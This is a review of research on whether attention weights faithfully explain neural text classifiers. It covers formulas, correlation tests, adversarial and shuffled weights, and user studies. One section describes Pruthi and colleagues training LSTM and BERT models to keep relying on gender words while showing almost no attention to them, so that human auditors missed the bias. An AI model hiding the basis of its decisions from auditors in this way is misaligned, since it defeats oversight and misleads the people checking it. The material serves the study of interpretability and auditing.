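# Do attention weights show which inputs a model uses? The evidence, and the effects of setting extreme weights to 0 or 1

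## What attention weights are, and what it means for them to explain a prediction

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines information from several positions in an input, most often the words of a text, into a single vector. The network computes an attention weight for each position, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the position's share in the combination. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) used attention to help a translation system draw on the relevant source words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network built around attention, and today's large language models derive from that design.

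The weights for one mixture sum to 1 and are easy to display, so people often present them as showing which words decided the output. Researchers have disputed this interpretation since 2019, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reported that neither side had definitive theoretical support.

### From scores to a weighted sum

Attention uses three kinds of vector. A query represents the place in the network that is gathering information. Each input position has a key, which the network compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information available from that position. In most designs, the network produces keys and values by multiplying its internal vectors by matrices learned during training.

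Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, divide what follows into scoring, alignment and averaging. Comparing the query $q$ with the key $k_i$ gives an attention score $e_i$, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_i$. The output $c$ is the sum of the value vectors $v_i$, each multiplied by its weight:

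$$e_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. This is the scaled dot-product attention of Vaswani and colleagues, who write it for many queries at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. The older additive version computes each score with a small neural network, and the other two steps are the same.

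If each key for the three-word review "truly dull film" has four entries, and the query's dot products with the three keys are 2, 6 and 0, then dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scores of 1, 3 and 0.

| Word | Attention score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly | 1 | 2.718 | 0.114 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.114) |
| dull | 3 | 20.086 | 0.844 | (−2, 0) | (−1.688, 0) |
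| film | 0 | 1.000 | 0.042 | (1, 1) | (0.042, 0.042) |
| Sum | | 23.804 | 1.000 | | (−1.646, 0.156) |

The network passes on only the vector in the last cell, (−1.646, 0.156).

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so each weight is relative to the others. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave every weight unchanged, while raising the score of "film" alone would lower the weights of the other two words. Finite scores never produce a weight of exactly 0, or of exactly 1 when there is more than one position. Vaswani and colleagues get exact zeros by setting some scores to minus infinity. This step, called masking, stops the network from using later words while it generates earlier ones.

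Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ makes the weights less extreme. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Without the division, vectors with many entries would produce widely spread scores, and softmax would give nearly all the weight to one position. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this slows training, because softmax then barely responds to small changes in the scores.

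### One attention layer, or many

Most experiments from 2019 to 2021 studied a text classifier with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates its internal vector, called a hidden state, at each word. A bidirectional one reads the text in both directions and joins the two hidden states for each word. *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes a review classifier in which each word's joined vector summarises the whole sentence, with emphasis on the words around it. The classifier's query is a learned vector that is the same for every text.

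Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested a plain form of this design. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, turns $T$ words into hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$. The attention layer computes one weight per word, and the classifier makes its prediction $\hat{y}$ from the weighted sum alone:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

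The vector $\theta$ holds learned parameters, and $\sigma$ converts the result into probabilities. The hidden states serve as the value vectors. Everything the classifier uses passes through this one sum, so a text of 20 words has 20 weights, one per word, and a reader can display them over the words as a heat map.

In a transformer, each position has its own query, which is applied to the positions of the same text. This is called self-attention. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. The encoder of the original transformer, the half that reads the input, has six layers of eight heads. For a 20-word sentence, each head computes 20 × 20 = 400 weights, so the encoder computes 19,200. At each position, the network joins the outputs of the eight heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the existing vector. A small network then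 transforms each position separately. The next layer repeats these steps on vectors that already combine information from different positions.

Information can reach the output by routes that a given head's weights do not show. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) points out that the input to an attention layer is not necessarily the input to the model. Getting one number per word from a transformer also requires picking a layer and a head, or choosing a rule for combining thousands of weights. Results from recurrent classifiers therefore may not hold for transformers.

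### The belief under dispute

People began reading attention weights as explanations in translation, where the weights had a natural meaning. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted them as a grid of French words against English ones and described the grid as an intuitive way to inspect which words corresponded. For example, when their system translated "the man" as "l'homme", it gave weight to both "the" and "man" in producing "l'". The choice among "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun that follows.

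Researchers soon interpreted attention weights the same way in tasks with no such word-by-word correspondence. Yang and colleagues wrote that attention gives "insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". They supported this with plots of the weights on single words. The weight on "good" tended to be low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while "bad" showed the opposite trend. A person would expect this pattern, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether a different weight on "good" would have changed the predicted rating. Their own comparison also suggests that learning the weights improved accuracy only modestly. On one set of Yelp reviews, the model reached 68.2% accuracy with learned weights and 67.0% with equal ones.

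*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) predicted heart failure from the records of about 263,000 patients and used large attention weights to identify the hospital or clinic visits that influenced a prediction. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of self-attention. Even after the dispute had begun, Brauwers and Frasincar called each weight "a direct indication" of the relative importance of a feature vector.

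The most quoted statement of the belief that attention explains how models work comes from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016). It called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", at least for tasks such as translation and summarisation, where outputs line up with inputs. Jain and Wallace quoted the first part as a summary of the common view and left out the qualification.

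Two 2017 papers also raised doubts about attention in translation models. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* argued that attention does not align words in the way older statistical systems did, and compared the attention weights with the output of a standard alignment program. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* called the match between attention and alignment "a commonly held assumption" and tested whether closer agreement went with better translation.

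Jain and Wallace stated the general belief as a testable claim that inputs with high attention weights are "responsible for model outputs". As far as they knew, nobody had formally evaluated this claim. They acknowledged that one of them had earlier presented attention as a source of interpretability.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation should achieve. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation can easily be one without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be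 the worst outcome in this case, because it has legal consequences and the judge is unlikely to doubt it.

People's approval of an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking heat maps and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlighting about how the model works.

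*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) used attention to pick out the passages of a clinical note that supported each diagnosis or treatment code, and a physician judged the passages to be meaningful explanations. This judgement supports the plausibility of the explanations, but it does not show whether the model would have assigned the same code without those passages. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) argues that whether attention explains anything depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness, and that evidence against faithfulness does not invalidate work that aimed at plausible rationales.

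Testing faithfulness is harder, because no one has a record of the model's true reasoning to compare with. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

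All of these assumptions are open to challenge. Two programs can compute the same function by different steps, and the words "not" and "dull" do not contribute independently to the meaning of "not dull". A heat map still depends on something like the last assumption, because it assigns a separate number to each word.

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and so will disagree with the model on some input. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given group of inputs. This question is more useful, but answering it requires a standard for "faithful enough", which the field did not have. Jain and Wallace likewise wrote of their own tests that how strongly weights should agree with other measures of importance is "an admittedly subjective question".

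### The word, the hidden state and the output of one head

A large attention weight can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that, in one head and for one query, the value vector at a position made up a large share of the mixture, say 84%. This is true by construction, so no experiment could refute it. A stronger claim is that the hidden state at that position had a large influence on the final output. The strongest is that the word at that position had a large influence, which is what a heat map printed over the text conveys.

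Suppose that a bidirectional classifier reads "not a dull film", places most of its weight on the position of "dull" and predicts a positive review. The hidden state at that position may encode "dull, but negated", because the network read "not" before computing it. Even if this hidden state drove the prediction, a heat map that colours only "dull" would be misleading, because "not" was just as necessary. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing of information was why attention explained the predictions of recurrent models poorly, since their hidden states may reflect every word of the text. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who defended attention, also described it as providing an understandable weighting of hidden states.

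Some models process each word separately before attention, so the vector at each position depends only on the word there. Jain and Wallace also trained classifiers of this kind for comparison. Choi and colleagues had made a similar choice in RETAIN three years earlier, arguing that recurrence in the hidden states hinders interpretation.

Even in RETAIN the attention weight is not the whole of an input's contribution. The contribution of medical code $k$ at visit $j$ is

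$$\omega = \alpha_j \, W(\beta_j \odot w_k) \, x_{j,k}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of the visit, $\beta_j$ is a second set of weights on the entries of the visit's vector, $w_k$ is the learned vector for the code, $W$ holds the output parameters and $x_{j,k}$ records whether the code is present. The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry. A visit with a large $\alpha_j$ can still contribute little if the other factors are small, or if they cancel.

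### Measures of importance and of change

To test the claim about words, researchers need a measure of a word's influence that does not come from attention. The most direct is leave-one-out importance, which is how much the output changes when they delete the word and run the model again. Li and colleagues measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label and found that some words had negative importance, meaning that deleting them made the correct label more likely. Deleting "lacks" had this effect in a favourable review that said the film "lacks in originality" but praised its intelligence and style. Attention weights cannot represent this effect because they are never negative.

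Gradient importance measures how fast the output changes as the numbers representing a word vary slightly. Jain and Wallace took the absolute value of this rate and held the attention weights fixed while computing it, so their value leaves out any effect a word has by changing the weights. They did not regard either measure as ground truth.

Kendall rank correlation, written $\tau$, measures how similar two orderings of the same words are. It is the number of word pairs that both orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical orderings give 1, reversed orderings give −1, and a value near 0 means no relation. If attention ranks the example words as "dull", "truly", "film" and leave-one-out ranks them as "dull", "film", "truly", two of the three pairs agree and one disagrees, so $\tau$ is 1/3. Because all pairs count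 equally, the arbitrary order of hundreds of irrelevant words in a long document can lower $\tau$ even when both measures agree on the few words that matter.

Total variation distance (TVD) measures how much a prediction has changed. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i} |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

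If a prediction changes from 90% negative and 10% positive to 70% negative and 30% positive, the distance between the two predictions is 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of attention weights are. It compares each set with the average of the two, $\bar{\alpha}$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

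The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two identical sets of weights is 0. Its maximum is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, whatever the length of the text. Two sets of weights reach the maximum only when no position has nonzero weight in both, as when one puts everything on "dull" and the other everything on "film". Swapping the weights of "truly" and "dull" in the example gives 0.31, a little under half of the maximum.

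## Comparing and replacing attention weights in trained text classifiers

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, they should rank the words of a text in much the same order as other measures of importance do, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on ten datasets and found that neither held consistently.

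Seven of the datasets involve sorting texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, baseball and hockey posts, or hospital discharge summaries with and without a diabetes code. Two consist of questions about a text, and the last involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. Average length ranges from 8 words in the simplest question-answering task to about 2,200 in one of the hospital datasets. Most of the results are for the bidirectional LSTM classifier. The comparison models use what Jain and Wallace call an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately before the attention layer.

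### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace ranked the words in every test text by attention weight, gradient importance and leave-one-out importance, and computed Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings. The table gives the mean $\tau$ for nine of the tasks, as a range where it differs between output classes.

| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
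|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia (discharge summaries) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
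| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI task 2 (questions about short stories) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

When no words tie, two rankings agree on the order of a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of word pairs. A $\tau$ of 0.40 therefore means they agree on 70% of pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0.08 means they agree on 54%, barely better than chance. Across tasks, the mean correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. Most individual correlations on long documents were statistically significant, but Jain and Wallace attributed this to length, because even a weak correlation reaches significance over two thousand words.

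The contrast between the encoders supports their suspicion that mixing reduces agreement with attention. However, part of the gap is built in, because in the averaging model, with the weights held fixed, the gradient for a word is its attention weight multiplied by a factor specific to that word. Leave-one-out scores are less directly linked to the weights, because the model recomputes the weights after each deletion. These scores also agreed with attention more closely in the averaging models than in the LSTMs, by about 0.375 on average.

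Jain and Wallace conceded that noise from irrelevant words can lower $\tau$, but doubted that it explains the low values, because the same noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. The only exception was SNLI. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures about the few most important words.

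Wiegreffe and Pinter, who disputed most of the rest of the paper, found this experiment convincing and did not contest it.

### Shuffled weights and equal weights

Jain and Wallace next kept the hidden states fixed and randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions. They did this 100 times for each text, measured each change in the output by total variation distance, and took the median. For many texts, the median change was small even when the original weights were concentrated on one or two words. For one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of 0.006.

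The clearest exception was the Diabetes task, where shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal when the model had predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words are highly reliable signs of the diagnosis and that the predicted probability drops when those words lose their weight. A summary of a patient without diabetes contains no corresponding words, so shuffling the weights has less effect.

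Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with a simpler test. They trained the same LSTM with all attention weights fixed and equal, then compared its F1 score with the ordinary model's. F1 combines two error rates into one number, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | F1 with learned weights | F1 with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
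| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On the two news datasets, classifiers performed hardly better with learned attention weights than with equal ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that these datasets cannot be used to settle the dispute, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped both from their later tests and kept SST as a borderline case. If a classifier can do without attention, it is not surprising that shuffling the weights does not change its output.

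This only partly answers the shuffling experiment. The equal-weight model is a new model trained without attention, so its score shows whether the task requires attention, not whether the original model depended on the weights it had learned. People who display a heat map for a news classifier usually haven't run this check, but they can first train the equal-weight version and see whether accuracy falls.

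The kind of task also matters. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes work by Vashishth and colleagues that separates tasks with one text from tasks with two, such as translation or inference between sentences. Vashishth and colleagues found that with one text, attention acts much like a gate on each hidden state, and they argued that its weights should not count as explanations. With two texts, altering the learned weights damaged performance considerably. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed a similar pattern in Jain and Wallace's plots, where randomly shuffling the weights disturbed answers to questions about CNN articles much more than it disturbed two-way classifications.

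### Searching for very different weights

Random shuffling is an undirected test. Jain and Wallace also ran a search for weights that differ as much as possible from the model's own and still give nearly the same output. They called these adversarial weights. If $\alpha$ stands for the original weights on a text $x$, and $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ for the alternatives, the search maximises

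$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)})$$

subject to

$$\mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(x, \alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat{y}(x, \alpha)\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The first sum increases as the alternatives move further from the original weights, and the second increases as they move further from one another. The limit $\epsilon$ on the change in output was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes across many possible answers add up. In practice, the procedure penalised alternatives that exceeded the limit, and Jain and Wallace reported the largest divergence among those that stayed within it.

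For many texts, the divergence came close to its maximum of 0.69, so the alternative weights hardly overlapped with the model's own. In the review above, an alternative that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" gave essentially the same output. Jain and Wallace expected texts with one dominant weight to be harder to manipulate, but they found only a weak tendency in that direction. Diabetes was again the exception, because when the model had predicted the disease, the search could not move the weights far without changing the output.

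The form of the classifier helps explain why the search succeeds so often. In a two-way task, the prediction depends on a single number, $\sum_t \alpha_t (\theta \cdot h_t)$, so any weights that leave this sum unchanged also leave the prediction unchanged. An average IMDb review has 179 words and therefore 179 weights, which have to satisfy only two equations. The weights must sum to 1, and the weighted sum must keep its value. If the recurrent network has carried the evidence from "waste" into the hidden state at "was", moving weight from one word to the other changes the weighted sum very little.

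The limit of 0.01 is also less strict than it looks when a model is confident. If the probability of a positive review falls from 0.998 to 0.988, the sum inside the classifier falls from about 6.2 to 4.4, a drop of more than a quarter. The replacement weights may therefore have noticeably weakened the evidence without crossing the limit.

Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly objected that attention weights are not free parameters, because the model computes them from the text using a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that component and chose new ones separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce the new weights. Bibal and colleagues cite a stronger objection from Ju and colleagues, that a network with such weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model". Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019),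 in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, added that nobody would have relied on these alternative weights as explanations, since the model does not output them.

Jain and Wallace had conceded that the attention component might assign a low likelihood to the adversarial weights. Jain responded further in *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), a joint talk in which he and Wiegreffe looked back on the dispute. He agreed that researchers should study the component that computes the weights rather than a single heat map, but asked why, in that case, people show heat maps for a handful of examples.

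### Ordinary variation and a trained adversary

A claim that two sets of weights are very different needs a baseline, because ordinary training runs also end with different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained eight LSTMs that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, the weights were similar across runs. On Diabetes, the weights for patients without the disease varied widely, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found for that class are less remarkable. In their 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe offered an alternative reading, that if a new random seed gives the same predictions but different weights, a reader has reason to doubt both sets of weights as explanations.

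To find an adversary that met their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model. Its parameters had to serve for every text in the dataset, so it could not choose its weights one text at a time. With $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original model, the training loss on each text was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

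The first term keeps the predictions close to the original ones. The second rewards attention weights that differ from the original ones, and a larger $\lambda$ strengthens this reward.

On IMDb, one adversary had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original model, even though their attention weights had almost nothing in common (the average divergence was 0.615 out of a possible 0.69). On Diabetes, a divergence of 0.409 did not lower the F1, but at 0.646 the F1 fell to 0.690, below the 0.706 of the model with equal weights. Learned attention had helped more on Diabetes than on any other dataset tested, and the adversary could not completely replace the original weights there without losing that benefit.

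Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in prediction against the divergence of the weights. A curve that stays flat as divergence grows means that the weights are easy to manipulate. Most of their curves had this shape, and only the one for the positive class of Diabetes was close to the opposite shape. They acknowledged that this "does lend support" to the claim of manipulability, but said that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search considerably exaggerated the effect, because it reached greater divergence with a much smaller change in prediction than any trained model did.

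In their fourth test, they checked whether the weights are useful outside the model that computed them. They trained a small network that processes each word without access to its neighbours and combined its outputs using weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
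| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights were the best guide on three of the four datasets and almost as good as the best on Anemia. The adversary's weights were much worse on the other three datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed the Anemia result to that dataset having mostly positive cases and a few highly predictive words, with the adversary's weights staying closer to the original there.

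These scores are good evidence that the learned weights are not arbitrary, because the weights direct a second network to words that help with the task. They are weaker evidence that the LSTM's predictions depended on those words. The LSTM computed its weights after reading the whole text, so the weights may also have given the word-level network information about context that it could not get otherwise.

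### Whether an explanation must be unique

A disagreement about whether an explanation must rule out others underlies the experiments with replacement weights. Jain and Wallace held that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the negative prediction, and that if two incompatible heat maps go with the same output, showing one of them as the reason is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

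A long review often contains several passages that would each be enough for a negative verdict. A heat map that highlights only one of them is incomplete but not wrong. Jain and Wallace had considered this case and thought a model should highlight all the plausible explanations, though they accepted that some people might be content with one sufficient explanation. In the 2023 talk, Jain agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used.

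Jain's question distinguishes two situations in which the search will find very different weights that give the same output. In the first, the text contains several sufficient reasons for the classification, and the model weights one of them heavily and relies on it. In the second, evidence from one word is present in many hidden states, and where the model puts the weight has little effect on the output. The original heat map is an accurate partial account only in the first situation.

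Wiegreffe and Pinter held that plausible explanations need not be unique. They accepted that the demand for uniqueness is well defined in a stricter sense, where an explanation identifies the inputs responsible for an output, and they trained an adversary for this reason. They concluded that the adversary's success should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights.

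Jacovi and Goldberg identified assumptions behind tests of faithfulness. They linked Jain and Wallace's experiments to the assumption about similar inputs, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's mainly to the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. But a trained adversary is a different network from the original model, so it may compute its predictions differently, and its unusual attention weights could accurately reflect that computation. The experiments with trained adversaries show that good predictions do not determine the weights, but they do not show that the weights of either the original or the adversary misrepresent how that model works.

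Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, tried to restore uniqueness by removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They treat the difference between any two sets of weights that produce the same weighted sum as noise and project it out. The result, which they call efficient attention, is the same for all such sets. For example, if the vectors at "waste" and "was" were identical, efficient attention would divide their combined weight equally, however the model had divided it.

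Naim and Asher then compared the efficient attention of the original models with that of adversaries made with Wiegreffe and Pinter's algorithm, using the 2019 datasets. The two were close where the adversary reproduced the original predictions well. The match was worse on 20 Newsgroups, the smallest dataset, where the adversary also reproduced the predictions badly. When they instead replaced the weights with ones whose efficient attention was clearly different, the predictions changed roughly ten times as much on most datasets.

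This weakens the argument that one heat map is as good as another, because some apparently opposite heat maps are the same once the part of the weights that doesn't affect the weighted sum is removed. But the guarantee covers weights that give the same weighted sum, and the 2019 dispute was about weights that give the same prediction. Since a two-way classifier reduces the weighted sum to one number, many different sums lead to the same prediction, and efficient attention can differ among them. The method also assigns weights to hidden states rather than words, so it doesn't account for how a recurrent network mixes information from different words in each hidden state.

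### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi and colleagues approached the problem from the side of someone who wants to mislead an auditor. They chose words that a model needed for its task and trained the model to give them almost no attention. If $m_i$ is 1 for each forbidden word and 0 for the others, the training adds a penalty

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_i \alpha_i m_i\Big)$$

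to the usual loss. The penalty is zero when the forbidden words have no weight and grows without limit as their total weight approaches 1.

They tested this on four classification tasks:

- Telling surgeons from other physicians in short biographies. Most of the surgeons were men, and Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to strengthen the link. The forbidden words were indicators of gender.
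- Identifying gender in Wikipedia biographies, with labels that came only from the pronouns. The pronouns were forbidden.
- Judging the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated Wikipedia sentence. The whole review was forbidden.
- Predicting from a reference letter whether a university admitted the student. The student's rank and percentile were forbidden.

The table gives the results for a bidirectional LSTM, with a mild penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) in the last two columns. "Weight" is the share of attention on the forbidden words.

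| Task | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Weight, ordinary training | Accuracy with penalty | Weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Gender | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| Sentiment with distractor | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |
| Admission | 74.7% | 77.5% | 4.9% | 76.9% | 3.9% |

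In the first two tasks, the attention on the forbidden words vanished and accuracy did not change. Since no model could reach that accuracy without those words, the models must still have been using them. The deception worked less well in the other two tasks. The sentiment model lost much of its accuracy. A stronger penalty on the admission model removed the attention on the forbidden words but also lowered accuracy to 74.2%, no better than without those words. With BERT, a larger pretrained transformer, the deception worked in all four tasks with little or no loss of accuracy. On sentiment, BERT's accuracy stayed near 91% while the largest attention weight on the review from any head in the last layer fell from 96.2% to less than 0.01%.

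Pruthi and colleagues also found how the models used pronouns despite giving them little attention. After training, they set the weights on pronouns to exactly zero and retested the gender classifiers. The LSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had already copied the information into neighbouring hidden states. The accuracy of a simpler model, with attention directly over separate word vectors, fell to about 50%. That model could not move the information between words, and had instead made the pronoun vectors much longer. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much to the sum as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

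This experiment avoids Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to edited weights, since trained models compute these weights themselves. The gender task also comes close to having a known answer, because its labels were based only on the pronouns. With ordinary training, the LSTM placed 96.8% of its weight on the pronouns, as a faithful heat map should show. Adding the penalty made the map wrong. The experiment shows that a low weight does not prove that a model ignores a word, and that a reader who does not know how a model was trained cannot rule out a misleading map. It does not show that ordinary attention is usually misleading.

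The researchers then showed three graduate students heat maps for the surgeon and physician task. Each student saw 50 biographies with each of three kinds of map and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the penalised model, although that model was just as accurate and depended on gender in the same way. The students then rated how far the highlighted words determined the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave the ordinary maps 3.00 and the deceptive ones 2.67.

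The three readers also saw maps from an adversary of Wiegreffe and Pinter's type. These maps hid gender equally well but scored only 1.00 for trust, because they usually put all the weight on one uninformative word. The penalised model's maps were more believable because they still highlighted words such as "medicine". Three readers is a very small sample, though they agreed almost perfectly.

### Trust and reliance

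In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) measured how explanations affected trust and reliance among 180 participants with no background in machine learning. Participants saw pictures of birds with an image classifier's labels. One group saw no explanations, and each of eight other groups saw one kind. Afterwards, participants predicted which images the classifier would get right and which it would get wrong. Akula and Zhu defined reliance by how well participants predicted both.

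Five of the explanations were heat maps over the image, and the groups who saw them did no better than the group without explanations. Two other kinds of explanation led to significantly better results, one showing how much a concept such as stripes mattered and the other showing what change to the image would have led to a different label. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the three other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. Heat maps also did not help people tell more reliable classifiers from less reliable ones.

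The five methods made these heat maps from gradients, from internal feature maps, or by altering parts of the image. Despite the paper's title, none of them used attention weights, because the classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layer. Akula and Zhu called the results attention maps because they highlight regions of the image. Their findings may also apply to heat maps of attention weights, because the two kinds of map look similar, but Akula and Zhu did not test this.

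Akula and Zhu assumed faithfulness rather than testing it, and chose image classification because earlier work had reported that attention maps match feature importance there. A map can be faithful and still not help someone predict when a classifier will fail. Conversely, readers in Pruthi and colleagues' study gave a fairly high score to maps that concealed what the model was using. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation.

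### Agreement without a ground truth

Jain and Wallace's correlation test does not rely on human opinion, but it compares attention with measures that might be wrong themselves. Chaszczewicz points out that using agreement as a test assumes that one of the compared methods is nearly ideal. Jain and Wallace argued that attention disagreed with both gradients and leave-one-out, while those two agreed with each other. They did not claim that either measure was nearly ideal.

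That argument is weaker for transformers. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with five newer measures of word importance, on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. It used attention rollout, which follows the weights from layer to layer, to reduce the transformer's many heads and layers to one number per word. On DistilBERT, the mean $\tau$ between attention rollout and the other methods was between 0.05 and 0.27 across five datasets. The other methods hardly agreed with each other either. LIME, which fits a simple model to the output on altered copies of the text, had correlations of 0.00 to 0.29 with the remaining four. Closely related methods agreed more, such as Integrated Gradients and a variant of it, at 0.39 to 0.55.

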